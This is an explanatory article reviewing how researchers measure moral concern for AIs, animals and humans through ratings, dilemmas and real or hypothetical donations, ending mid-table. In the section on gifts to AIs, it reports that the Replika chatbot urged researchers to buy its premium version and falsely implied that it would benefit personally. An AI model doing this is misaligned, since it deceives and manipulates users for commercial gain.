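# Moral dilemmas and charitable giving as measures of concern for AIs, animals and humans

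## What moral concern is and how researchers measure it

Moral concern is caring about a being's interests for its own sake. Most people feel it for other humans and, to a lesser degree, for animals. Psychologists now also study whether people feel it for artificial intelligences (AIs) such as robots and chatbots. Researchers cannot observe concern directly, so they infer it from how people describe their own attitudes, whom they would save or harm in an emergency, and how they divide money.

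These methods can give conflicting results for the same person. Suppose Maria takes part in an online study. She reads about a man who torments a household robot for fun and rates his conduct 6 on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). In the next scenario, a building is on fire and she can carry out either the robot or a dog. She picks the dog. The researchers then give her $10, which she may keep or share between a dog shelter and a group that campaigns for the welfare of AIs. She keeps $7, gives $3 to the shelter and gives nothing to the AI group.

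Maria's rating is a self-report, a person's own rating of their attitudes. The fire is a trade-off dilemma, in which helping or sparing one being means failing or harming another. The $10 is a donation task, in which participants divide money or tokens among recipients, or between a recipient and themselves.

Maria's answers are compatible, even though her rating suggests that she cares about the robot and her gift suggests that she does not. She may care a little about robots, more about dogs, and even more about her own rent. She may also have disliked the man's cruelty without caring about the robot at all.

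### Concern, standing, liking and belief in feelings

A being has moral standing, which many philosophers call "moral status", if its interests count morally in their own right. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, contrasts a person with a painting. There may be a duty not to damage either, but only the person matters for their own sake. *Moral Status*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, traces the difference to interests, since things can go well or badly for a person but not for a painting or a car. Whether a being has standing is an ethical question, while whether someone feels concern for it is a psychological one. Someone can feel concern for a toy that has no standing, or feel none for an animal that does.

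It is hard to measure with a questionnaire whether someone cares about an entity for its own sake. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic works on the subject and found that some scholars base their arguments on effects on the artificial entities and others on effects on human society. Someone who wants robots treated well only because cruelty makes people callous has no moral concern for robots in the sense used here, but could still give the same answer of 6 as Maria.

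Liking a being is also different from thinking that it should matter morally. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, asked 508 Americans which of two kinds of being they personally liked more, and which should matter more from a purely ethical point of view. On both 7-point scales, 4 meant "equally". Participants who compared humans with animals liked the two about the same (an average of 4.11) but thought that humans should matter much more (5.25). Those who compared dogs with pigs liked dogs far more (5.7) but thought that dogs should matter only slightly more (4.48).

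The result for humans was less consistent than the result for dogs. A further study by the same researchers named particular animals (chimpanzees, elephants and pigs) and widened the liking scale to include "care more about" and "have stronger feelings about". People then reported liking humans more as well. They still liked dogs more than the other animals but gave them all the same moral status. So how much people like a being is a poor guide to how much they think it matters, and small changes in wording can make the two harder to tell apart.

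Moral concern for a being is also different from believing that it can feel. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) first told children and adults stories in which a boy pushes or insults another boy, a robot or a toy bear, and asked whether the victim was hurt. They then reasoned that a person might accept that something suffers and not care morally that it does, so in the next experiment they asked whether the act was "okay". This question measured moral concern more directly, but they conceded that a child could call it wrong to push a robot over for reasons other than the robot's own sake.

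### Experience and agency

Believing that something has feelings is different from being concerned about it, but the two tend to go together. The best-known evidence comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which used 2,399 completed online surveys. The surveys covered 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey had a single question, such as which character is more able to feel pain, and respondents answered it for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

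The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The 18 capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Agency, the capacity to plan and control oneself, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. Respondents could rate the same being very differently on the two, and they saw God as having much agency and little experience.

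Gray and colleagues next calculated how strongly these perceptions correlated with the personal judgments, on a scale from −1 to 1. Respondents would find it more painful to harm characters to which they ascribed more experience, or ability to feel (0.85). The correlation with agency, which includes the ability to plan, was much weaker (0.26). Judgments about whether a character deserved punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22).

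This finding has shaped much of the later research. The correlations are across 13 characters rather than across people, so they show that characters with more perceived experience get more protection on average, but not that a person who sees more feeling in a robot will protect it more than someone who sees less. Reinecke and colleagues provide some evidence about differences between people. Among 148 children aged 5 to 10, those who ascribed less experience to a victim tended to find mistreating that victim more acceptable, and experience predicted these judgments more strongly than agency did.

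The wording of a question matters too, because asking whom people would save may give different results from asking whom they would hate to hurt. Gray and colleagues printed every question they used in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). The harm question asks which character it would be "more painful for you to harm", which is about the respondent's own distress and only indirectly about right and wrong. Another question asks which of two characters the respondent would save from an event that would destroy all trace of both. Answers to that question correlated with both experience and agency, as did answers about liking.

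People tend to attribute agency to robots but little experience. Reinecke and colleagues randomly assigned 156 American adults to rate a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear on scales from 0 to 3. The robot averaged 1.79 for agency and 0.34 for experience, close to the toy bear's 0.29 for experience.

### Hypothetical and costly choices

A hypothetical choice is one that participants know will have no real consequences. In a costly choice, participants have to give up something real to act on their concern. Maria made a hypothetical choice about the fire and a costly one about the $10.

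Many tasks that published research treats as measures of behaviour are hypothetical. In one of their studies, Caviola and Capraro asked people to imagine that they could help only one of two beings. The pair was either a human and a highly intelligent chimpanzee or a dog and a pig. Participants answered on a 7-point rating scale that ran from "definitely" one being, through flipping a coin, to "definitely" the other. In their next study, they asked how people would distribute $100 between two charities, and they described the results as closer to real-world giving. But participants only said what they would do with the $100, and they earned 18 cents for taking part.

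A hypothetical dilemma is thus best understood as a self-report with a forced comparison. The comparison adds information. Someone can rate harm to a human, a dog and a robot as equally terrible without having to choose between them, but in a dilemma they have to rank the three. The ranking shows only their priorities, though, and people can care a good deal about something they give low priority. Maria left the robot in the fire, but she might have run back for it if the dog had been safe.

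The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* warns against inferring a being's moral status from the strength of the reasons to save it. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan hold that death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. On that view, there is far more reason to save a human than a rabbit, even if the two have equal status. The same could apply to AIs. If Maria assumed that the owner could restore the robot from a backup, her choice is weak evidence of how much she thinks robots matter.

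*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found a very large gap between imagined and real choices. The researchers gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken or cancel it, and could multiply whatever they kept, up to £200. They watched the shocks on a video that they believed was live, but the researchers had recorded it in advance. On average, they kept £12.52. A separate group of 26 people read a description and said they would keep an average of £1.53. Everyone in the first group kept some of the money, while only 7% of the second group said they would.

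Some of that gap may come from the format, since one group made 20 decisions about small sums while watching a hand react and the other answered a short written question. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues added more context to the hypothetical version, and the answers moved closer to the real behaviour. The samples were also small. Even so, the written answers seem to have been a poor estimate of what people do when real money is at stake.

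People can overestimate or underestimate their generosity when their choices are hypothetical. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes a dictator game, a donation task in which one person alone decides how much to keep and how much to give. When no money was at stake, participants overestimated how much they would give. In another game, which tested generosity, they underestimated how generous they would be. With nothing to gain or lose, participants seem to have favoured an equal split, which hid the differences between them.

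A choice can also have real consequences for other people but little effect on the participant. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a preprint by the social psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or to redirect it to a third. The pain was real, but it fell on somebody else whatever participants chose. By contrast, participants in a study described in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) believed that they were giving up their own money. The researchers told 208 Oxford students about a plan for painful medical experiments, on human infants in one version and on young pigs in the other, and let them give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing it. Students gave an average of 52 pence for the infants and 21 pence for the pigs. The plan was fictional, but the students did not know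 that.

### What makes a measure valid

Whether any of these tasks measures moral concern is a question of validity. *Construct validity* (LaPlume, Al-Hoorie and colleagues) defines the term as the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Under the American Psychological Association's testing standards, in APA's *Validity*, validity applies to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. A donation task could therefore be a valid measure of generosity but a poor measure of concern for robots.

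Researchers can check a measure by comparing it with other measures of the same thing. If people who rate harm to robots as very wrong also give more to protect robots, that is some reason to trust both the ratings and the gifts. Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, a participant who wants to look kind may inflate both the rating and the gift. Disagreement is even harder to interpret, because it shows that something is wrong but not which measure is flawed.

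People may give for reasons other than moral concern. Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children four tokens each. The children could exchange any tokens they kept for a prize, and could give some to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Children who ascribed more mental life to a recipient tended to give it more, which suggests that the game measured at least some moral concern. But some children gave tokens to the rock, and the researchers suspected that children were more generous than usual because an experimenter was watching.

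The other check is predictive validity, or how well a measure predicts the behaviour it should. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) reports that scores on a speciesism questionnaire are stable and predict real-world decisions. Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. The evidence for dilemmas is mixed. *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys* (Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant, 2018) had 208 people face a choice about shocking mice (the shocks were fake) and found that their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. Hypothetical answers had some predictive power in the later experiment with human volunteers, but Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, called the connection "only very modest".

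That experiment also showed that choices can reflect more than concern. When participants faced the same decision a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Others said they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Similarly, in Caviola and Capraro's $100 question, both liking and moral status predicted how people split the money. Which mattered more depended on whether the instructions told participants to rely on emotion or on reason.

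There are three main ways to interpret a case like Maria's. One is that self-reports are sound, so her rating is a fair guide to her moral attitudes even though she gave nothing. Another is that choices that cost money are better evidence, because she could call the cruelty wrong for free but had to give money to do anything about it. The third is that choices in experiments often measure something else, such as liking, fairness or a wish to look good, so hers may neither support nor undermine what she said.

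## The case for trusting what people say

The main argument for self-reports is that they ask about the attitude directly. If researchers want to know whether Maria cares about robots for their own sake, they can ask her. Her choice in the fire is harder to interpret because it may have had little to do with how much she thinks robots matter. Researchers can also word a question to prevent misunderstandings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked respondents to rate how much different capacities contribute to deserving moral consideration. Respondents were told that a being deserves moral consideration if it "matters for its own sake", though not necessarily as much consideration as a human gets.

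Self-reports can also cover many entities on one scale. Twenty-six entities make 325 pairs, far too many to write a separate dilemma for each. But one person can rate a dozen entities in one sitting, and researchers can then compare any two of them. Researchers can also repeat the same questions every year or two to see whether a population's views are changing.

### Rating 26 entities

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used ratings to compare 14 AIs with 12 other entities. The AIs included ChatGPT, Siri, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a self-driving Tesla, the humanoid robot Sophia and the robotic puppy Jennie. The other entities included an adult human, a toddler, five animals, a river, a corporation and a rock. The study recruited 975 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant saw 13 randomly chosen entities, each with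 a picture and a two-sentence description.

Two questions measured moral standing, which the researchers call "moral patiency":

- "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?"
- "To what extent does this entity deserve to be treated with moral concern?"

Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and the researchers averaged the two answers. Reliability, measured with Cronbach's alpha, was 0.88. This statistic approaches 1 when answers to different questions rise and fall together, so people who gave an entity a high score on one question usually gave it a high score on the other.

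Participants rated every AI below an ant, the lowest-scoring animal. The adult human averaged 95.39 and the rock 11.74. The AIs ranged from 18.41 for Roomba to 35.92 for Jennie. The gaps between AIs and animals were large by the usual statistical standards, except that Jennie and Sophia were only a medium distance below the ant.

The scores also varied as expected if they measure moral concern. Among the AIs, moral standing was 0.43 points higher for each additional point of perceived experience and 0.20 points higher for each additional point of agency. This fits the earlier finding by Gray and colleagues that people are more reluctant to harm characters they think can feel.

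The river's high score for moral standing is harder to explain, because participants rated it well above any of the AIs yet thought it had almost no capacity to feel. Some may value rivers for their own sake, but others were probably thinking of the fish in the river or the people who drink from it. The self-driving car raises a similar problem, because it had one of the four highest scores among the AIs and damaging a car is expensive for its owner. Ladak and colleagues concluded from an extra analysis that such costs were unlikely to explain their results, but they acknowledged that two questions could not fully separate concern for an AI from concern for its owner. A high alpha does not rule out this problem, because answers to both questions could reflect the same unrelated worry.

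### A national survey

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, has tracked American attitudes since 2021 with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) calls the results the first nationally representative data on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have positive and negative experiences.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) reported the first wave in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. They recruited 1,232 adults with help from the polling company Ipsos and balanced the sample to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They asked how much moral concern respondents had for 11 types of AI, from personal assistants to exact digital copies of human brains. They also asked how people should treat sentient AIs, and whether respondents would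 support policies or campaigns to protect them.

The answers depended heavily on the question. About 75% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the group of beings that count morally. Both figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed and exclude those with no opinion. The same people agreed much more strongly with the moral circle statement when it was about animals or the environment. The kind of entity accounted for about 24% of the variation in the answers.

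The second wave, in April and May 2023, came a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) asked 1,169 adults almost the same questions as in 2021 and compared 93 results across the two years. Only nine changes were statistically significant. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in current systems, and had more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. Concern for some other types of AI rose slightly and support for protecting sentient AIs fell slightly, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

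Pauketat (2026) writes in *2025 End of Year Summary* that moral concern for AI welfare "significantly increased" between 2021 and 2023. The 2023 report supports a narrower conclusion, that concern rose for at least one type of AI while support for AI rights did not. The lack of change elsewhere is some evidence for the method, because the arrival of ChatGPT might have changed far more answers if people were making them up on the spot. However, a bias that affects every wave equally would also produce stable results.

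For the third wave, in late 2024, the institute surveyed 1,099 adults recruited through Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that the more representative Ipsos group averaged 3.98 out of 7 on questions about the treatment of sentient AIs, and 3.81 on support for policies and activism on their behalf. Both averages are just under the midpoint of 4, the score the researchers give to "No opinion".

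Prolific and Ipsos respondents differed on 82% of the questions, and Prolific users had less moral concern for AIs (an average of 2.51, against 2.94 for Ipsos). This was surprising because they also had more exposure to AI, which usually goes with more concern. Demographic differences explained only 4.3% of the gap, so researchers could not easily correct for it. Since the 26-entity study relied on Prolific, its scores for AIs may be too low for the country as a whole. Its ranking of AIs below animals is more reliable, because the representative AIMS samples of 2021 and 2023 showed the same order.

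The institute ran another wave in 2025, but Pauketat's summary of that year gives no results from it.

### Which features raise concern

Ratings show how much people care about an AI but not why, and people may not know why themselves. A year before the 26-entity study, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) addressed this problem with a conjoint experiment, a market research method that measures how much each feature of a product affects people's choices.

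They showed 13 pairs of imaginary AIs to each of 1,163 participants, also from Prolific, who chose which AI in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of 11 features. One AI might cooperate with humans to a great extent, make no moral judgments and have a robot-like body, while the other might cooperate somewhat, make some moral judgments and have a human-like body.

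The method works because the researchers set the features at random. Across some 30,000 descriptions, the AIs that expressed emotions were, on average, the same in every other respect as those that did not. If participants picked the emotional ones more often, the emotions must have caused the difference, and the researchers could learn this without asking participants to explain their choices. The effect of a feature is the probability that participants pick an AI with it minus the probability that they pick one without it, averaged over the combinations of the other features.

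All 11 features made participants more likely to pick an AI as the one that would be worse to harm:

| Feature | Comparison | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | To a great extent vs. not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | To a great extent vs. not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | To a great extent vs. not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent vs. not at all | 17.6 |
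| Body | Human-like vs. none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | To a great extent vs. not at all | 12.2 |
| Purpose | Companionship vs. entertainment | 11.5 |
| Uses human language | To a great extent vs. not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | To a great extent vs. not at all | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | To a great extent vs. not at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence | To a great extent vs. somewhat | 8.4 |

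These results differ from what people say matters when researchers ask them directly. In a preliminary study by Ladak and colleagues, another group rated the importance of 24 features, and cooperation came first, language fourth and the ability to recognise emotions eighth. In the experiment, recognising emotions had a much larger effect than language, and three other features had larger effects than cooperation. So people's choices can reveal influences on their moral judgments that they would leave out of their own explanations.

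An important limitation of the experiment as a measure of concern is that participants had to pick one of the two AIs, so even someone who thought no AI matters would have given 13 answers. The effects therefore show what makes harming one AI seem worse than harming another, but not whether people think harming either would be very wrong.

It is also unclear whether the choices reflect concern for the AIs' own interests. An AI that tries to avoid damage behaves like something that can be hurt, but this behaviour had only about half the effect of acting on moral judgments. The researchers suggest that people find AIs threatening and give them moral consideration only if they seem well-intentioned. If so, some participants may have been rewarding good behaviour, much as people might feel worse about harming a kind stranger than a rude one who would suffer just as much.

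### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Early studies of the moral circle treated it as a single boundary, with each being either inside or outside. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that allows for degrees. Participants place each being in an inner circle of moral concern, in an outer circle, on the fringes or outside the moral boundary. The more beings they place near the centre, the higher their total score.

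The scale measures where people place beings in their moral circle, and Crimston and colleagues tested whether this is connected to what people would give up for them. People with higher scores said they were more willing to sacrifice their lives to save others, including animals and plants. Higher scores also predicted volunteering, which is more convincing evidence, since a stated willingness to die for a plant is just another self-report. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022) compared 36 countries and found that smaller moral circles were associated with low trust in other people and a perception of greater economic inequality.

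In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) added AIs to a 12-item version of the scale and gave it to 283 Americans. Participants gave each entity 0 to 3 points, and the average total was 17.29 out of a possible 36. Ladak and colleagues note that participants placed robots and AIs further from the centre than apple trees and murderers.

A high total is weak evidence about a person's attitude to AIs in particular. Answers about neighbours, refugees, chimpanzees and chickens tended to rise and fall together, while answers about robots, AIs and apple trees formed a separate group. Totals correlated only weakly with support for AI rights policies (0.30) and with the amount participants donated to charity (0.17).

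Answers to questions specifically about AIs correlated much more strongly with one another. Support for AI rights policies correlated at 0.77 with willingness to campaign for AI rights, and at 0.72 with how highly people valued the feelings of future AIs. This supports the ratings somewhat, although people gave all three in the same sitting and may have inflated them together.

### When agreement is free

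Critics of self-reports can point out that agreement requires no sacrifice. A participant can put all 12 beings in the inner circle, because including robots does not require excluding refugees. People can also agree that sentient AIs deserve respect without acting on it or even believing that such AIs exist. In 2024, only 17% of the representative AIMS sample believed that they exist.

In the first AIMS wave, people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to AIs. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern for one group may spill over to others, but the same pattern would appear if some people just agree with most statements. They also found that vegans gave AIs more consideration than other people did. This fits spillover better, since vegans have already changed their behaviour for the sake of another group.

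People can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, which casts more doubt on high ratings than on low ones. In the 26-entity study, participants could have given ChatGPT 100 points without taking any away from the ant, and they still rated it far lower. They had little apparent reason to hide strong concern for chatbots, unless they thought it would look silly. So the low ratings are fairly good evidence that most people have little concern for current AIs.

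Small positive scores are less informative. Even the rock averaged 11.74, which may reflect politeness, careless answers or an unusual idea of what it means to harm a rock. The Roomba scored less than seven points higher.

Because a rating doesn't require people to give anything up, it can also record weak concern that would not show up in a choice like Maria's between a robot and a dog.

The objection is most serious when researchers use ratings to predict which protections people would accept. In 2021, Americans supported a global ban on developing sentient AI more than a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. The second ban may have been less popular because it would deprive people of useful labour, although Pauketat and colleagues caution that some respondents may not have thought that "consent" applies to AIs. Support for the first ban does not necessarily show concern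 for AIs either, because people who were more cautious about developing sentient AI tended to find AI more threatening but did not have more moral concern for it.

In their report on the second wave, Pauketat and colleagues compare the possible future of sentient AIs to the situation of farmed animals today. People could accept that AIs are sentient and have interests, as many already do with animals, without giving AIs the legal protections those interests would require.

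## The case for trusting costly choices

Maria loses nothing by giving dogs a high rating, but each dollar she sends to the dog shelter is one she can't spend on rent. Her gift therefore suggests that helping dogs matters more to her than whatever else she would have bought with the money. People who trust costly choices therefore consider the gift better evidence of her concern than the rating.

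Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they would do, and revealed preferences, which are what they actually do. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) measures revealed preferences because stated ones are open to demand effects, in which participants change their answers after guessing what the researchers want. It also cites evidence that what people say they would do with machines does not always match what they do when money is involved. Participants can still give money to please the researchers, but they have to give up that money to do so.

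*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that someone who cared only about money would give nothing in a dictator game, because the recipient has no way to respond. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can reject a low offer, so even a selfish person may have a reason to share. A gift in a dictator game needs another explanation. Concern for the recipient is the obvious one, although the same paper attributes gifts to the discomfort of breaking a social norm of equal splits.

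Costly choices are most informative when people give. Maria's $3 donation is fairly good evidence that she cares about dogs. The fact that she gave nothing to the AI group is much weaker evidence that she doesn't care about AIs, because she may have needed the money or doubted that the group could help.

### Dividing $100 between humans and animals

In one common donation task, participants divide a fixed sum between two charities. Everyone gives away the same total, so differences in wealth or general generosity can't affect the result. Researchers often hold the charities' effectiveness constant. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, participants divided money between a charity for children in their own country and one for children around the world, and the instructions described the children as equally needy.

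The task doesn't show whether participants would have given anything at all. The wording also affects what it measures. In one version from the same paper, participants were asked for the "right allocation" and told to ignore their own feelings, which makes their answers closer to moral judgments than to gifts.

Kahane and Caviola summarise an experiment in which 140 people each divided $100 between a charity for humans and an equally effective charity for animals. On average, they gave $68 to the human charity and $32 to the animal charity. Kahane and Caviola take this as evidence that people will sacrifice much more for humans than for animals.

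The original report, by Caviola and colleagues, shows that participants made no sacrifice. They earned $1.70 however they divided 100 points. The researchers promised to donate a single sum of $100 in proportion to everybody's answers, and they did, so each participant controlled about 71 cents of the researchers' money. Caviola and colleagues acknowledged the problem and wrote that the answers were better described as resource allocation than as truly behavioural.

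It is tempting to read the result as showing that people think humans count about twice as much as animals. The arithmetic does not support this. Participants read that $10 given to either charity would spare one individual a day of pain and suffering. Suppose that Maria wants to do as much good as possible, and that she counts a day of human suffering as *w* times as bad as a day of animal suffering. If she gives *x* dollars to the human charity and the rest to the animal charity, the good she does is

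(*wx* + 100 − *x*) / 10 = 10 + (*w* − 1)*x* / 10.

If *w* is greater than 1, every dollar she moves to the human charity increases the total, so she should give it the full $100, whether she thinks humans count 1% more than animals or a thousand times more. She would be willing to split the money only if *w* were exactly 1, and then every split would be equally good.

People who split the money must therefore have also wanted something else, such as fairness to both groups or not leaving one with nothing. We can recover the "twice as much" reading if we assume that each extra dollar to the same charity feels less worthwhile than the last. If the value of a gift grows with the logarithm of its size, the best split matches the ratio of the weights, and 68 to 32 means that humans count 2.1 times as much. If the value grows with the square root instead, the same split means they count only 1.5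 times as much. The results give no reason to prefer either assumption.

The average also may not match any participant's choice. Suppose 36% of participants had given everything to the humans and the other 64% had split the money equally. The average would still have been $68, and the answers would have varied nearly as much as Caviola and colleagues found, but no participant would have chosen a split close to two to one.

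Participants also divided points between dogs and pigs, and the result was almost the same, at 69 to 31. If splits measured moral importance, dogs would outrank pigs by about as much as humans outrank animals. Yet when Caviola and Capraro asked directly, people said that humans should matter much more than animals but that dogs should matter only slightly more than pigs.

A similar split can appear when species plays no part. In a British experiment on charity overheads, about 40 people divided £100 between two charities that both saved human lives. One saved five lives for every £100 and the other saved two. Participants gave an average of £65 to the first charity and £35 to the second, although giving it all to the first would have saved more lives. Some may have disliked the first charity's high administrative costs. Still, people may often split money about two to one when they prefer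 one charity but don't want to abandon the other.

The $68 average shows that participants favoured humans, by a margin too large to be due to chance. But it is poor evidence of how strongly they favoured humans, and no evidence of how much they would have paid to help either group.

### Keeping the money or giving it away

Researchers can find out what people would pay by letting them keep whatever they don't give. In *The unintended detrimental effects of pursuing a professional vocation*, Palma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with 222 university students, 96 of whom were studying or preparing to study veterinary medicine. Each student received $10 to divide with an animal charity and another $10 to divide with a human charity. They could choose from five charities of each kind, and the donations were real.

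The veterinary students have chosen years of study, and often heavy debt, to work with animals, so if gifts reflect concern, they should give more to animals than other students do. They gave the animal charities $4.79 on average, while the other students gave $3.83. The two groups gave similar amounts to the human charities ($4.39 and $4.13), which suggests that the veterinary students were not just more generous overall. Women gave about $1 more than men, and more of the veterinary students were women, but the gap in gifts to animals was still 97 cents after the researchers adjusted for gender, age, income and other characteristics.

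The students outside veterinary medicine gave only 30 cents more to humans than to animals. Human charities received 52% of their donations, compared with 68% in the experiment by Caviola and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the participants and charities were different, but the form of the task probably matters too. When people divide one sum between two charities, they can give more to humans only by giving less to animals. When they have a separate $10 for each, giving to one doesn't reduce what they can give to the other. Dividing one sum therefore measures priorities, while separate sums come closer to measuring how much people care about each group.

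Keep-or-give tasks are imperfect measures of concern too. A student who gives $2 may care less than one who gives $5, or may just be poorer. Letting people pick a familiar charity makes them less likely to hold back because they dislike the only one on offer, but it also defines the cause less precisely. For example, the five "human" charities in this experiment included the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation.

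The size of the gap between humans and animals also depends on what the gift is for. The Oxford students described by Kahane and Caviola could give part of their £3 payment to oppose painful medical experiments. They gave about two and a half times as much when the subjects were human infants as when they were young pigs. Each student read about only one of the two, so nobody had to rank them. The students could also spend time writing down arguments against the experiments, and 38% did so for infants, compared with 19% for pigs.

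Giving time is a sacrifice only if people are free not to give it. Caviola and colleagues followed their $100 experiment with one in which 99 students commented on a charity's promotional material. The students could choose a group seeking legal rights for chimpanzees or one providing shelter for homeless people, and a third chose the chimpanzee group. The researchers describe this as a clearly behavioural measure, but the instructions told every student to help one charity or the other, so choosing the chimpanzee group took no more time than choosing the homeless one. The task therefore measured students' priorities, as the $100 split did.

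Participants can also give to a particular recipient instead of a charity, as in the game in which children gave tokens to a robot. Doubts about a charity's honesty or competence then can't affect how much they give. In *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, adults watched a video of a human or a robot before deciding how much money to share with it. They shared more than two and a half times as much with the human (an average of 27.5, against 10.6). The task doesn't measure what participants think the recipient will do with the money, which matters much more for a robot than for a human.

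### When the stakes are only partly real

Real donations are expensive, so researchers often make only some of the stakes real, for example by carrying out a few randomly picked choices in full. Von Schenk and colleagues had participants make 30 choices about money and paid out one of them. Participants could not know which choice would count, and they would lose the full amount if a generous one was picked, so they had a reason to take all 30 seriously.

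An experiment can also pay out a small fraction of every stated gift. In the British overheads experiment, 250 people said how much of £100 they would donate to charities that saved human or animal lives. They were told that the scenario was hypothetical but that a portion of the donations would go to charity, and the experimenter passed on 5% of the stated amounts. A promise of £100 therefore gave the charity £5 and cost the participant nothing. Participants who saw a single charity said they would give between £48 and £79 on average, depending on the charity. The students in the experiment by Palma and colleagues, who could keep what they did not give, gave between 38% and 48% of their money. The two groups differed in other ways, but people are probably more generous when giving costs them nothing.

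Real consequences can affect people's choices even when they have nothing at stake themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) modeled a donation choice on the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to intervene so that fewer people die. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could intervene and send $7 to Helen Keller International instead, to provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the chosen donation for one in ten participants, and the donations did not affect anyone's pay.

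Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to someone else. For some this was another participant, and for others it was an AI. In the first study, which had 800 participants, 17% handed the decision to the AI and just under 7% to the other person. The second study, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, added a hypothetical version:

| Possible decision-maker | Handed over the decision, hypothetical | Handed over the decision, real |
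|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Making the donation real increased the gap between the AI and the human from about 5 percentage points to 14, so the hypothetical version alone would have badly underestimated it. But some of the increase may have another cause. Participants in the hypothetical version also knew that they would never have to choose between the charities, even if they kept the decision for themselves.

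These results reflect trust in AI, or the wish to avoid responsibility, rather than concern for AI, since the AI was a possible decision-maker and the donations were for children. But the experiment raises a doubt about self-reports. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, those facing a real decision rated its capacity for feelings higher than those facing a hypothetical one (1.83 against 1.70). Hüholt and Szech suggest that people adjusted their beliefs to justify handing over the decision. The effect was small, but if they are right, what people say about an AI's mind depends partly on what they find convenient to believe.

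### What a gift to an AI is

Maria's $3 will buy food for dogs. It is much harder to say what $3 could do for an AI, which has nothing it obviously needs to buy. Most people seem to agree. von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey of 299 people who rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that machines need or desire money. The average was 26, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement was higher, at 65, that a machine can be programmed to behave as if it desires money.

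Outside the laboratory, money people pay to an AI usually goes to a company. When the researchers asked the companion chatbot Replika whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged them to and indicated that it would benefit personally, though it would have received nothing. ChatGPT would not have received anything either, and when asked the same question, it replied that such payments did not benefit it.

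One solution is to give the money to an organisation that campaigns for AIs, as in Maria's study. But then a refusal may reflect doubts about the organisation. Such a charity is also hard to make comparable with the others. Caviola and colleagues could tell participants that $10 would spare one human or one animal a day of suffering, but nobody could truthfully say the same about AIs, because nobody knows whether any AI suffers or what it would cost to prevent it. A participant who gives the AI charity nothing might care a great deal about AI suffering but doubt that there is any.

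The other solution is to treat the AI as the recipient and decide what happens to "its" money. Von Schenk and colleagues examined the instructions of 160 experiments on how people behave towards machines and found that 132 didn't tell participants what would happen to the machine's money. The rest followed several different rules. The researchers then compared these rules in a study of 899 decision-makers, who chose repeatedly between an option better for themselves and one better for their partner. Some played a dictator game, and others a game in which the partner moved first.

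| Who received the partner's money | Earlier experiments using this rule | Rate of sharing |
|---|---|---|
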